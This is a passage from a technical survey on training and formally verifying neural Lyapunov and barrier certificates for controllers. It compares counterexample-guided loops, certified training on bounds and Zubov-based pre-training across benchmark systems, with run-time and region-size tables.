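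Preciado tested whether the counterexamples themselves helped, using a model of two connected power generators. He compared the loop with a learner that used the same loss but only its initial sample of states. Both succeeded in all 20 runs on the smallest of three domains and in none on the two larger ones. He then gave the verifier eight times as many boxes and rechecked the final metrics. On the middle domain, two metrics from the loop passed and none from the fixed sample did. Those two had been valid from the start, but the verifier could not confirm it within the original limit on boxes. Two successes are too few to show that counterexamples improved training.

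### Four ways to fail

Yang and colleagues list four ways in which their own loop can fail and suggest a cause for each.

| What happens | Cause |
|---|---|
| The search keeps finding counterexamples until the iteration limit, so verification never starts | The search is too inefficient, or training forgets earlier repairs |
| The search finds nothing, but the verifier keeps rejecting the certificate | The search misses the remaining counterexamples |
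| The verifier exceeds its time limit | The mixed-integer program is too complex |
| V becomes positive everywhere, so the certified set is empty | Training excludes too many safe states |

The first failure has another possible cause: each repair may create new counterexamples, as in the one-dimensional example without a margin.

The verifier can also reject repeatedly for the reason Preciado describes. Evaluating V at the returned state x and at f(x) identifies the cause. If V(x) is zero or below and V(f(x)) is positive, the search missed a real violation and needs more starting points or steps. If x is not a violation, the learner needs a larger margin or the verifier needs tighter bounds. A loop can go through repeated rejections for a while and still recover, as on Robot Arm.

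A timeout does not show whether the certificate is valid. Timeouts should be addressed mostly in pre-training, when activation pattern alignment can reduce the number of linear pieces before the loop starts.

An empty certified set passes verification, so both guarantees hold even though the certificate is useless. A program that stops at the first proof should also check how many safe states the certificate covers.

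Yang and colleagues trace all four failures to difficult search, a shrinking certified set and computationally demanding verification, and they expect these problems to persist as the number of state variables grows. They do not list another possible cause, a network too small to represent any useful certificate. With such a network, a gradient-trained loop would show one of the same four symptoms, and more iterations would not help. The cutting-plane methods can detect this problem within their narrower families, because they stop with a proof when no candidate remains.

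## How many fine-tuning iterations the loop needs

Yang and colleagues' loop needed between 1,100 and 25,200 fine-tuning iterations to produce a verified certificate on each of the nine Cersyve-9 tasks. The longest run, on Robot Arm, took a little over 14 minutes on an eight-core desktop processor. They report that two earlier loops for Lyapunov functions took hours on systems with six state variables and certified only small regions. The table gives their main results, with the time per iteration calculated from the other columns.

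| Task | State variables | Iterations | Fine-tuning time (s) | Time per iteration (s) | Verifier calls | Final call (s) | TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 1,200 | 28.5 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.940 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,100 | 31.4 | 0.029 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.962 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 6,900 | 175.0 | 0.025 | 1 | 11.6 | 0.911 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 5,900 | 184.7 | 0.031 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.750 |
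| Quadrotor | 4 | 1,600 | 55.3 | 0.035 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.906 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 2,400 | 83.3 | 0.035 | 1 | 171.5 | 0.404 |
| Point Mass | 4 | 8,600 | 321.7 | 0.037 | 4 | 48.2 | 0.594 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | 6,300 | 333.7 | 0.053 | 2 | 311.9 | 0.872 |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 25,200 | 853.8 | 0.034 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.403 |

The iteration counts exclude pre-training, which took another 100,000 weight updates on every task. They are also a poor measure of verification time, because each verifier call counts as part of the iteration that triggers it, however long the call takes.

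### State variables and iterations

Yang and colleagues write that the loop generally needs more iterations as the number of state variables rises, because violating states become harder to find. The two ends of the table fit this pattern, with the two-variable tasks needing about 1,000 iterations and the six-variable task needing 25,200.

Between the lowest and highest dimensions, the number of iterations shows no clear trend. Quadrotor has four variables and needed less than a quarter as many iterations as Unicycle, which has three. Robot Dog has five and also needed fewer than Unicycle. The four tasks with four variables needed from 1,600 to 8,600 iterations. Since there is only one task each with three, five and six variables, the results cannot separate the effect of dimension from other differences between the tasks.

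The type of safety rule predicts the count better. The four tasks with a nonlinear rule (an obstacle or a wall) needed between 6,300 and 25,200 iterations, and the five with simple bounds needed between 1,100 and 5,900. If the rule made no difference, the chance of the four highest counts falling on those four tasks would be 1 in 126. That figure overstates the evidence, because some other feature of the tasks could have matched the counts equally well by chance, and the tasks with nonlinear rules also have more variables on average. But projected boundary search failed on the same four tasks, so the pattern is worth testing properly.

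The number of iterations also depends on how much of the safe set the certificate has to cover. On Robot Arm, the loop took 25,200 iterations to produce a useful certificate with regularization, compared with only 3,500 without it, but the certificate from the shorter run was useless. Cart Pole's count in the table is low partly because its certificate covers only 40% of the safe states.

The choice of method can affect the number of iterations as much as the task does. On Cart Pole, plain backtracking took 26 times as many iterations as boundary-guided backtracking, a larger ratio than that between the highest and lowest counts in the table. When Yang and colleagues ran the loop without activation pattern alignment, boundary-guided backtracking or entering state regularization, it exceeded the two-hour limit on Cart Pole, Point Mass and Robot Dog. Adding all three techniques cut the total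 time, including verification, by a factor of about ten or more on every task except the two smallest, and by a factor of about 100 on Quadrotor.

### What one iteration costs

A search for violations of one condition that starts from 1,000 states, takes ten gradient steps from each and allows up to 20 backtracking attempts per step can test about 200,000 trial states in one iteration. The number is usually lower because a step deep inside the set usually succeeds on the first attempt. Entering-state regularization adds 1,000 random states, and the iteration ends with a single weight update.

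These settings don't change with the number of state variables, and the value network grows only slightly. Evaluating it at one state takes 1,120 multiplications with two inputs and 1,248 with six, because most of them are between the two hidden layers. Nonlinear dynamics add a second small network.

The time per iteration varies only from 0.024 to 0.053 seconds, while the number of iterations varies by a factor of 23. Fine-tuning took 30 times as long for Robot Arm as for Double Integrator, with 21 times as many iterations and only 1.4 times as much time per iteration.

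Even these small differences in time per iteration are partly due to failed verifier calls, which are included in fine-tuning time. Robot Arm had 14 failed calls. If each took as long as the final call, they took 77 seconds in total, and the iterations themselves averaged 0.031 seconds. Robot Dog has the highest time per iteration and one failed call. At the rate of Quadrotor and Cart Pole, its 6,300 iterations would have taken about 220 seconds, leaving about 110 seconds for the failed call. This is plausible, since its final call took 312 seconds.

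A different search can change the iteration count much more. With enumeration, Clement and colleagues needed an average of 2,129 iterations on Robot Arm, less than a tenth of the original count. Yet in their main comparison, an average run with enumeration took 1,732 seconds, twice as long as the original run, so fewer iterations need not mean a shorter run. Together these figures imply about 0.8 seconds per iteration, including verifier calls, compared with 0.034 seconds in the original. This is not a fair comparison of the methods, because the hardware was different and the certificates covered far more of the safe set.

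### The two phases on Robot Arm

In Yang and colleagues' Robot Arm run, fine-tuning on the states found by the search removed most violations in about the first 10,000 iterations, and the TFR fell quickly. The verifier then found most of the remaining violations. This second phase took about 15,200 iterations, or 60% of the run, to deal with the counterexamples from 14 failed verifier calls and the few states that the search still found, and the TFR hardly changed.

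The loop probably spent much of the second phase waiting for enough quiet iterations to trigger a verifier call. Yang and colleagues do not list the required number among their settings, but their results suggest it is about 1,000. It cannot be much higher, because Pendulum finished in 1,100 iterations, including the wait before its only verifier call. On Robot Arm, 15 waits of 1,000 iterations would total 15,000, almost exactly the length of the second phase.

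If this estimate is right, the loop removed all the violations on the two smallest tasks in the first 100 or 200 iterations and spent the rest confirming that the search found no more. Robot Arm needed about 10,000 iterations, not counting those spent on confirmation. It would then be at least 50 times as hard as the two smallest tasks, a larger gap than the table suggests.

The program keeps training on stored counterexamples while it waits to call the verifier, so the wait is not entirely wasted, but its best length depends on how long the verifier takes. On Robot Arm, 1,000 iterations take about 31 seconds and the final verifier call took 5.5 seconds, so calling the verifier sooner would probably have saved time if the learner had still had enough updates to repair the last violation. On Cart Pole, one call takes as long as 4,900 iterations, so a longer search is worth the time if it prevents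 even one failed call. A program could time its verifier calls and adjust the wait to match.

### The original results and the 2026 re-run

Clement and colleagues say their PGD baseline is the method of Yang and colleagues, but it took far longer than the original on all four tasks the two papers share. The original times below are from single runs and exclude the final verifier call. The original TFRs are from the runs with boundary-guided search.

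| Task | Original, boundary-guided search (s) | Original, plain backtracking (s) | Re-run, PGD (s) | TFR, original | TFR, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 31 | 55 | 219 ± 39 | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| Unicycle | 175 | 3,964 | 5,793 ± 6,569 | 91.1% | 94.3% |
| Cart Pole | 83 | 4,590 | 8,326 ± 1,897 | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Robot Arm | 854 | Iteration limit | 7,955 ± 10,340 | 40.3% | 49.0% |

The re-run took about 6 times as long as the original boundary-guided runs on Pendulum, 31 times on Unicycle, 33 times on Cart Pole and 9 times on Robot Arm, with the time for the final call added to the original times.

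The most likely reason is that Clement and colleagues used a different search. They call it a PGD attack and do not mention boundary-guided backtracking. On Unicycle and Cart Pole, their times are within a factor of two of the original times for plain backtracking. Robot Arm doesn't fit as well, because plain backtracking reached its iteration limit there in the original experiments, while the re-run produced verified certificates.

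Tuning may explain some of the rest. Clement and colleagues tuned the settings for TFR and verifier calls, but not for running time. A longer wait before each call, or a more thorough search, can reduce the number of calls, and its only drawback is the added time, which the tuning did not penalize. The average TFR was higher than the original on all four tasks, which suggests some of the extra time went into keeping more of the safe set.

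For Pendulum, the published figures are detailed enough to separate the effect of more iterations from that of slower ones. The re-run took an average of 2,014 iterations, 1.8 times the original count, and each took about 0.11 seconds, 3.8 times as long as in the original. Slower iterations therefore account for more of the difference in total running time.

Slower hardware is an unlikely cause, because the re-run used newer server processors and a graphics card, while the original used a desktop processor. But a graphics card does little to speed up layers of 32 neurons, and each gradient step has to wait for the one before it. If the PGD search ran on the card, the overhead of starting thousands of tiny operations could have made each iteration slower.

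The times in the two papers may also cover different steps. The original fine-tuning times exclude pre-training, and Clement and colleagues do not say whether theirs include it. This could matter on Pendulum, but it cannot explain the larger gaps. Enumeration finished Pendulum in 108 seconds on average, so pre-training can hardly add more than that, and it should take about as long on the other tasks for networks of the same size.

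Finally, one slow run can greatly raise an average of three. If two of the three Robot Arm runs took equally long, the reported mean and standard deviation imply about 2,000 seconds for each and 19,900 for the third. A typical Robot Arm run may therefore have taken little more than twice as long as the original. The same calculation for Unicycle gives two runs of about 2,000 seconds and one of 13,400.

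The original table has one run per task, so the fourfold difference in iterations between Unicycle and Quadrotor may also be partly luck. The 20-fold difference between Robot Arm and the two smallest tasks is harder to attribute to luck.

### Two meanings of "iteration"

Yang and colleagues, like Clement and colleagues, count iterations that are much smaller than the full learner-verifier rounds in other papers. Edwards and colleagues' tool Fossil 2.0, for example, works in rounds and uses an SMT solver to check each candidate. A single round can contain hundreds or thousands of weight updates.

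Verifier calls are a better basis for comparison than iterations. The Robot Arm run took 25,200 iterations but called the verifier only 15 times, so it took 15 rounds in the older sense. Peruffo and colleagues needed between one and eight rounds for their barrier certificates. Training limits also use different units. Abate and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds and Yang and colleagues after 100,000 iterations, but this does not mean the second limit allowed a thousand times more training.

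Rounds also differ between methods. The branch-and-bound loop of Wang, Knoedler and colleagues makes 20 passes through its training data between verifier calls. In the last-layer method of Chen and colleagues, an "iteration" means choosing one new last layer and verifying it, without gradient training. Iteration counts are therefore a poor guide to compute unless the paper also reports what each iteration includes and how long it took. Clement and colleagues report iteration counts for the PGD baseline only on Pendulum, so readers can't tell whether the re-run on Unicycle, Cart Pole and Robot Arm needed more iterations than the original or just slower ones.

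## Training the controller together with the certificate

Most of the loops described so far keep the controller fixed, so they can remove a counterexample only by changing V. If the learner can also change the controller π, it can change the next state, f(x, π(x)). When a state leaves the certified set, the learner may then be able to fix this by choosing a control input that keeps it inside.

Suppose the one-dimensional example starts with a weaker controller, whose push is k times the distance from the centre, again limited to 1:

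f(x) = 1.5x − clip(kx, −1, 1)

With k = 0.4, a state with |x| up to 2.5 moves to 1.1x, so every state except the centre drifts outwards and eventually breaks the safety rule. No useful certificate exists if the controller is fixed at this k. If the learner can adjust k, any value from 0.5 to 2.5 makes all the states with |x| ≤ 2 safe. The forward invariance loss could not move the boundary b, but it does move k. At x = 1.9 the loss is 1.1 × 1.9 − 1.9 = 0.19, and raising k reduces it. No value of k extends the safe set beyond |x| = 2, because changing k does not change the limit on the push.

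This freedom makes the search harder, because updating the controller changes where every state goes next. A stored state that met the conditions may violate them after the update, even though V is unchanged. The termination proofs described earlier also no longer apply, because they need conditions that are linear in the trainable parameters. With V = px² and the controller above, the value of V at the next state near the centre is p(1.5 − k)²x², which is not linear because it contains products of the unknowns p and k.

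The true feasible rate also becomes a poor measure of quality. It counts only states that are safe under the current controller, so a bad controller with few safe states can have a high rate. Studies of joint training usually report the size of the certified region instead.

### Stability and safety

Most of these studies prove stability, which means that the system reaches a target and stays there. Chang, Roohi and Gao (*Neural Lyapunov Control*, 2020) point out that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not ensure safety, because the system can stray arbitrarily far before it returns. They also certify a region of attraction, a set of states that the system never leaves and from which it converges to the target. Such a region can certify safety as well as stability.

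Three of the four studies that shaped this line of work prove stability within a region of attraction. The fourth, by Mandal and colleagues, proves that a spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states on the way.

### An SMT solver in the loop

Chang and colleagues worked in continuous time, with a neural network as the Lyapunov function and, in almost all cases, a linear controller. Both learn from the same loss, in which V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory:

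L = average over samples of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)²

The solver dReal supplies the counterexamples. The Lyapunov network starts from random weights, while the controller starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) because gradient descent rarely finds a good controller from a random start. An LQR is a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the system near its target.

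The table gives the published run times, which appear to be in seconds.

| System | State variables | Learning time | dReal time | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 |
| Two-link robot balancing | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 |

The solver took at most 7% of the total time, so it was not yet the bottleneck for these small networks. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. The Lyapunov conditions hold within a radius of 6 of the target for the pendulum, 0.8 for the vehicle and 0.5 for the two-link robot. For the two larger systems, the researchers relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those proofs are weaker.

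*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* describes a more serious flaw in the vehicle result. The vehicle follows a circle, so it has to keep steering even when it is exactly on the path. The published code used a controller without a constant term, which steers straight ahead at that point. The target is therefore not an equilibrium of the system, and the proof of convergence to it is invalid. dReal would not necessarily detect this, because the check leaves out a small disc around the target.

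### Searching for the worst violation

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linear controller with a neural network. The dynamics are also modeled by a network, and all the networks use leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. This makes the whole system piecewise linear, so a MILP solver can check it exactly.

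A piecewise linear Lyapunov function needs some help near the target. If the target is at the origin, subtracting the network's output there makes V zero at that point. But the origin probably lies in the interior of one linear piece, so V would be negative on one side of it. Dai and colleagues add a second term to prevent this:

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0) + |Rx|₁

Here φ is the network, and |Rx|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx. The matrix R is trainable, but its form keeps this sum positive everywhere except at the origin. If R is large enough, V is positive around the target.

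The solver maximizes the violation, so it returns the worst counterexample instead of an arbitrary one. Dai and colleagues use the solver in two ways. In the first, they train on stored counterexamples, as is usual. In the second, they treat the largest violation as a function of the weights and reduce it by gradient descent. The second method stores no counterexamples, so none can become outdated when the controller changes, but the solver has to run again for every update.

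They applied the method to a pendulum and to quadrotors in two and three dimensions, where the trained controllers outperformed LQR. The method cannot work on some systems, such as a unicycle, which needs a kind of discontinuous controller that these networks cannot represent.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) argues that the dynamics of a real system are rarely a neural network, so its method works with general nonlinear dynamics. It finds counterexamples by gradient search and uses MILP for verification. The method produced certificates for a cart-pole with four state variables, but a result for an aircraft model with six depended on a bug. Verification was meant to skip only a tiny box around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1, but the code skipped every state in which any variable was below 0.1, which is about 47% of the domain. According to *Lyapunov-stable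 Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, training on this system failed after the developers fixed the bug.

### Gradient counterexamples with verification at the end

In the paper that reported this bug, the learner trains the controller and the Lyapunov function only on counterexamples from PGD, and the verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks the result only after training. Hongkai Dai co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 one, and the newer paper criticizes how the older methods define the certified region.

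The older methods first prove that V falls everywhere in a chosen box, then take the largest level set of V that fits inside it. This imposes an unnecessary condition on states outside the level set and leaves part of the box uncertified. For example, suppose a two-variable system moves from x to 0.9x in each step, and V is the squared distance from the origin. Every state in the square from −1 to 1 converges to the origin without leaving the square, but the largest circle inside it covers only 79% of its area. With six variables, the corresponding ball fills 8% of the box.

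The 2024 method requires V to fall only inside the region it certifies. For every state x in the box, one of two things must hold:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or

V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and f(x) is in the box

The certified region consists of the states in the box with V(x) < ρ, and κ sets how fast V must fall. The region can now extend to the sides of the box, as long as no trajectory from inside it crosses them. On a two-dimensional quadrotor with six state variables, the method succeeded only with this change. With the old condition, PGD kept finding counterexamples throughout training.

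This condition does not require the region to be large, so the loss also includes a term that pulls chosen states into the region. These states initially come from a level set of the Lyapunov function for LQR. Training starts with a small box and gradually enlarges it.

In the final verification, if α,β-CROWN cannot prove the condition for the first value of ρ, the program lowers ρ until a proof succeeds, then narrows down the largest value that works. A remaining counterexample therefore shrinks the verified region, whereas the loops described earlier would go back to training.

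The method also applies to controllers that cannot observe the full state. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from sensor readings. The proof has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The table gives the verification times, which do not include training.

| System | What the controller observes | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
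|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Path tracking | Full state | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| 2D quadrotor | Full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| 2D quadrotor | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 h |

These were the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers with this kind of limited observation. But the lidar quadrotor's region lies in a box that extends only 10 centimetres above and below the target height. Its controller has two layers of eight neurons, and its Lyapunov function is a quadratic polynomial instead of a neural network.

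Verification also became faster. On a cart-pole certificate from the 2023 method, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the MILP verifier took 448.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states

Mandal and colleagues start from a controller already trained by reinforcement learning. In their docking task, the spacecraft's state consists of two positions and two velocities. The permitted speed falls as the spacecraft approaches, so it has to slow down.

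Their simulations show that a controller can reach its goal reliably and still be unsafe. A controller with two layers of 16 neurons docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the speed limit in 30% of them. One with two layers of 32 neurons also docked every time but was safe in 5% of runs. One with two layers of four neurons was always safe but docked in 10% of runs.

The certificate has to satisfy three conditions, for constants α > β and ε > 0:

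- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, the value falls by at least ε in the next step.

If the spacecraft starts where V is at most β, the third condition keeps V at or below β until the spacecraft reaches the goal, so it never enters an unsafe state. Because V has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal in a finite number of steps. The proof gives only a loose limit on that number. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so if V falls by 1 on the way, docking could take up to ten million steps. In simulation, docking took between 50 and 60 steps for most controllers.

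The learner trains the controller and the certificate together, using counterexamples from the verifier Marabou and samples near them. The certificate has a fixed, high value at unsafe states and a fixed, low value at every goal state, so a step into the goal automatically counts as a decrease.

The difficulty grew quickly with the size of the starting region. Mandal and colleagues ran five trials of up to 12 hours for each region. With the certificate's values fixed at the goal and unsafe states, the loop certified starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. At 4 metres, every trial ran out of time. Without the fixed values, only one trial succeeded, and it was for the smallest region.

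Chaining certificates extended the certified region. The first controller is certified to bring the spacecraft from a small region to the dock. The second only has to bring it from a larger region into the set certified for the first, and so on. A simple program switches between controllers as the spacecraft approaches. A chain of five covered positions up to 11 metres along each axis, about 13 times the area, and took a little over 5.7 hours to train and verify.

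### Special starting points and small regions

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* argues that counterexample-guided training loops can usually only refine a controller and certificate that almost work already, so they depend on a carefully chosen starting point. It also argues that the regions they certify are much smaller than they could be.

The first criticism applies to the methods above. Chang and colleagues start from LQR, Mandal and colleagues from reinforcement learning, and the 2024 method uses LQR to choose the states its region should cover. To test this criticism, the researchers ran their own counterexample loop without the training stage that normally precedes it. The loop failed in every run on a cart-pole and a 2D quadrotor, and the resulting controllers did not even pass a test on simulated trajectories. With that stage included, every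 cart-pole run ended in a formal proof. The experiment does not test the older methods with the starting points they were designed for.

The two-stage method addresses the second criticism by enlarging the training box whenever simulated trajectories leave it and still reach the target. The table compares region volumes, averaged over the successful runs out of five. It includes the method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains on the verifier's bounds instead of counterexamples. Volumes are comparable only within a column, and a dash means the comparison has no result.

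| Method | Pendulum, 2 variables | Path tracking, 2 variables | Cart-pole, 4 variables | 2D quadrotor, 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* | 61 | 9 | 0.02 | – |
| *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | 71 | 24 | – | 2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 488 | 15 | 0.93 | 45 |
| *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* | 2,947 | 122 | 306 | 6,640,000 |

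The ratios look less extreme when converted to widths. The quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the next largest, which in six dimensions corresponds to being about seven times as wide along each axis. The cart-pole's region has 330 times the volume and is about four times as wide.

The quadrotor figure also has weaker support than the others. α,β-CROWN proved the two-stage result for the two-variable systems and the cart-pole, but for the quadrotor's full region, the evidence is that a strong PGD search found no counterexample. The 2024 method's quadrotor region is much smaller but has a formal proof. Proofs are harder for the two-stage method because it works in continuous time, where the verifier must also bound the slope of V.

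Verification time rose steeply with the number of variables. With two variables, α,β-CROWN needed three or four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and almost 11 hours on the same problems. The cart-pole took α,β-CROWN about 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. For a 3D quadrotor with 12 variables, more than a million simulated trajectories from the region all reached the target, so the controller may well work. However, longer PGD searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, which makes the certificate invalid.

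*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains controllers for systems whose dynamics depend on a changing parameter. Like earlier work, it finds counterexamples with PGD instead of an SMT or MILP solver. It then refines the region in a second stage.

For safety, a smaller result on the 2D quadrotor may matter more than the large region. α,β-CROWN proved that the set with V(x) ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. In continuous time, this required checking only a thin band at the edge of the set, which still took about 58 hours. The proof does not show that the quadrotor reaches its target.

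## Training methods that need fewer counterexamples

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* trains each of its two controllers for the 2D quadrotor on counterexamples in about eight minutes, but each proof takes more than an hour. The proofs take longer partly because training corrects the network at single states, while the verifier has to bound it over whole boxes of states.

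Li and colleagues object that training on counterexamples typically requires a specially designed starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify. Researchers have responded by training on the verifier's own bounds, by preparing the network better before the counterexample loop starts, and by exploiting the structure of particular systems.

### Valid certificates that are hard to verify

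In the one-dimensional example, the valid certificate with b = 1.889 was easier to verify than the one with b = 1.978. A loss based on counterexamples is zero for both, so nothing in the training favours the easier one.

Shi and colleagues describe the same problem in larger networks. Training on counterexamples often removes the noticeable violations but leaves the verifier's bounds loose, so the verifier has to split the domain into a huge number of small boxes.

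The final proof was already quick on most of the Cersyve-9 tasks, so faster proofs would help mainly on Cart Pole and Robot Dog.

### Training on bounds over boxes

Certified training penalizes an upper bound on the violation over a box of states, instead of the violation at a single state. If the bound is zero or below, the box contains no counterexample. Bound propagation computes the bound using differentiable operations such as matrix multiplication, so gradient descent on the network's weights can reduce it.

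The one-dimensional example shows how this works. The score s(x) = min{−V(x), V(f(x))} is positive only at a violating state. Take b = 1.88 and the box from 1.8 to 2.0, where the two terms are:

−V(x) = 1.88 − x, which is at most 0.08

V(f(x)) = 1.5x − 2.88, which is at most 0.12

The smaller of the two therefore cannot exceed 0.08. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't rule out a counterexample in the box. The box contains none, since the true maximum of s is −0.024, at x = 1.904. The bound is loose because it combines the worst case of the first term, at the left end of the box, with the worst case of the second, at the right end.

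The bound equals b − 1.8, so gradient descent would lower b to 1.8, removing safe states from the set only because the bound is loose. Splitting the box at 1.9 avoids this. V(f(x)) is at most −0.03 in the left half, and −V(x) is at most −0.02 in the right half. Both bounds are negative, so the loss is zero and b stays at 1.88. Linear bound propagation usually gives tighter bounds, but they also become loose over large boxes.

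Shi and colleagues use this approach to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together:

1. Divide the domain into a grid of tens of thousands of boxes.
2. For each box, compute an upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition.
3. Update the weights to reduce the bounds that are not yet safely below zero.
4. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box with a positive bound in half. The program tries each axis and chooses the cut that gives the lowest loss.
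5. When training ends, run α,β-CROWN on the whole domain.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat throughout training. A later update can raise the bound in a box that was already clear, and the program then splits that box too. Starting with small boxes everywhere would be wasteful, because most of the domain is easy to clear.

Counterexamples still play a minor role. In each box, a ten-step PGD search looks for the worst violation, which is added to the loss with a weight of 0.0001. Shi and colleagues write that this term removes most violations quickly, while the bounds make the result verifiable. The term also helps in boxes where the bound is still too loose to show whether a violation exists. Li and colleagues call such a term "an added empirical guard".

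Certified training can shrink the region too. Shi and colleagues therefore add a loss term that lowers V at randomly sampled states whenever the share of them inside the region falls below a target. Unlike random state regularization, this term switches off once the target is met. The target was 10% of the domain for most of the larger systems, but the verified region for the 2D quadrotor filled only about 1%.

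### Faster proofs and longer training

The table compares certified training with the counterexample method from the start of this section. Three of the researchers worked on both methods, so the baseline is partly their own. The verification times for certified training come from a verifier that starts with the boxes left at the end of training.

| System | Variables | Training, counterexamples | Training, bounds | Verification, counterexamples | Verification, bounds | Growth in region volume |
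|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min | 3.3 min | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.1 h | 49 s | 17 times |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

Verification was faster on every system, but some of the work had moved into training. Total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours on the 2D quadrotor with full state information, but fell from 9 to 2.8 hours on the lidar version. The regions grew less in width than in volume, since 164 times the volume in eight dimensions means about 1.9 times the width along each axis.

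For the 2D quadrotor, Li and colleagues say that the model from certified training is five times faster to verify. Shi and colleagues report a larger speedup in their current paper, where verification takes 144 seconds without the training boxes, about 27 times faster than the baseline. Li and colleagues cite the 2024 preprint of that paper, so their figure may describe an earlier version.

Without the saved boxes, α,β-CROWN had not finished verifying the largest system, the lidar quadrotor, after 12 hours. Certified training therefore did not make this network easy to verify from scratch, although its region was also much larger than the baseline's.

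Certified training may also be less reliable. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports five runs of each method on each of seven systems. The counterexample method succeeded in 30 of its 35 runs and the 2024 version of certified training succeeded in 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

The method assumes known dynamics and a domain small enough to cover with boxes. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training. About 96% of these were clear at the end, and α,β-CROWN examined another 154 million parts to finish the proof. With 12 variables, the same average resolution would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ boxes. The largest system so far has eight variables. Shi and colleagues tested only stability but expect the method to work for other safety properties.

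### Starting from Zubov's equation

A better starting network leaves fewer violations for the loop to remove. Yang and colleagues get one by pre-training their certificates on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The two-stage method similarly uses Zubov's equation for controllers that must bring a system to a target.

Most Lyapunov functions certify only part of the region of attraction. Zubov's equation has a solution W that marks out the whole region. W is zero at the target, between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at its edge. One such solution adds up the squared distance from the target along the trajectory and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

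W(x) = tanh(∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt), where x(0) = x

If the trajectory never reaches the target, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

Suppose a single variable x changes at the rate −x + x³. From any state with |x| < 1 it returns to zero, and from any state with |x| > 1 it escapes. The integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives:

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

This is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and exactly 1 at x = 1, the true edge of the region.

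In the first stage, one network learns W while a second learns the controller. Simulating every trajectory to its end would be slow, so the program simulates a short stretch and uses the first network's estimate for the rest, much as the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion uses the value of the next state. A stretch of 0.01 seconds can be enough.

The choice of training states matters as much as the equation. Training on states outside the region tends to shrink it, and states well inside give no information about how far it could grow. The program therefore uses gradient steps to collect one batch inside the current region and another where the network's output is close to 1. With random sampling, fewer than ten of 1,000 states would usually land in the final cart-pole region, which fills less than 1% of the training domain.

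The second stage is an ordinary counterexample loop with a PGD search. Extra loss terms keep the network's output nearly fixed at the target and at the edge of the domain, so that training on counterexamples does not reshape the region.

The researchers used a cart-pole and a 2D quadrotor to test what each part contributes. The table gives the share of runs that passed each check.

| Training | Simulated trajectories | PGD search | Formal proof |
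|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, with Zubov sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% on the cart-pole, no result on the quadrotor |

Without the first stage, counterexamples accumulated, but the first stage alone did not produce a valid certificate. Although its controllers worked in simulation, the PGD search found violations in every one. The counterexample loop is therefore still necessary, but it starts from a nearly correct network. The third row shows that the first stage helps only if it trains on suitable states.

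The method assumes known dynamics and a target where the system can come to rest. Its largest system with a full formal proof is the four-variable cart-pole.

### Certificates built from small parts

Some large systems consist of many small ones that affect only their neighbours, such as cars in a line or inverters in a power grid. Zhou and colleagues give each part its own certificate and combine the certificates into one for the whole system. Each Vᵢ measures how far part i is from its normal state, and it must satisfy:

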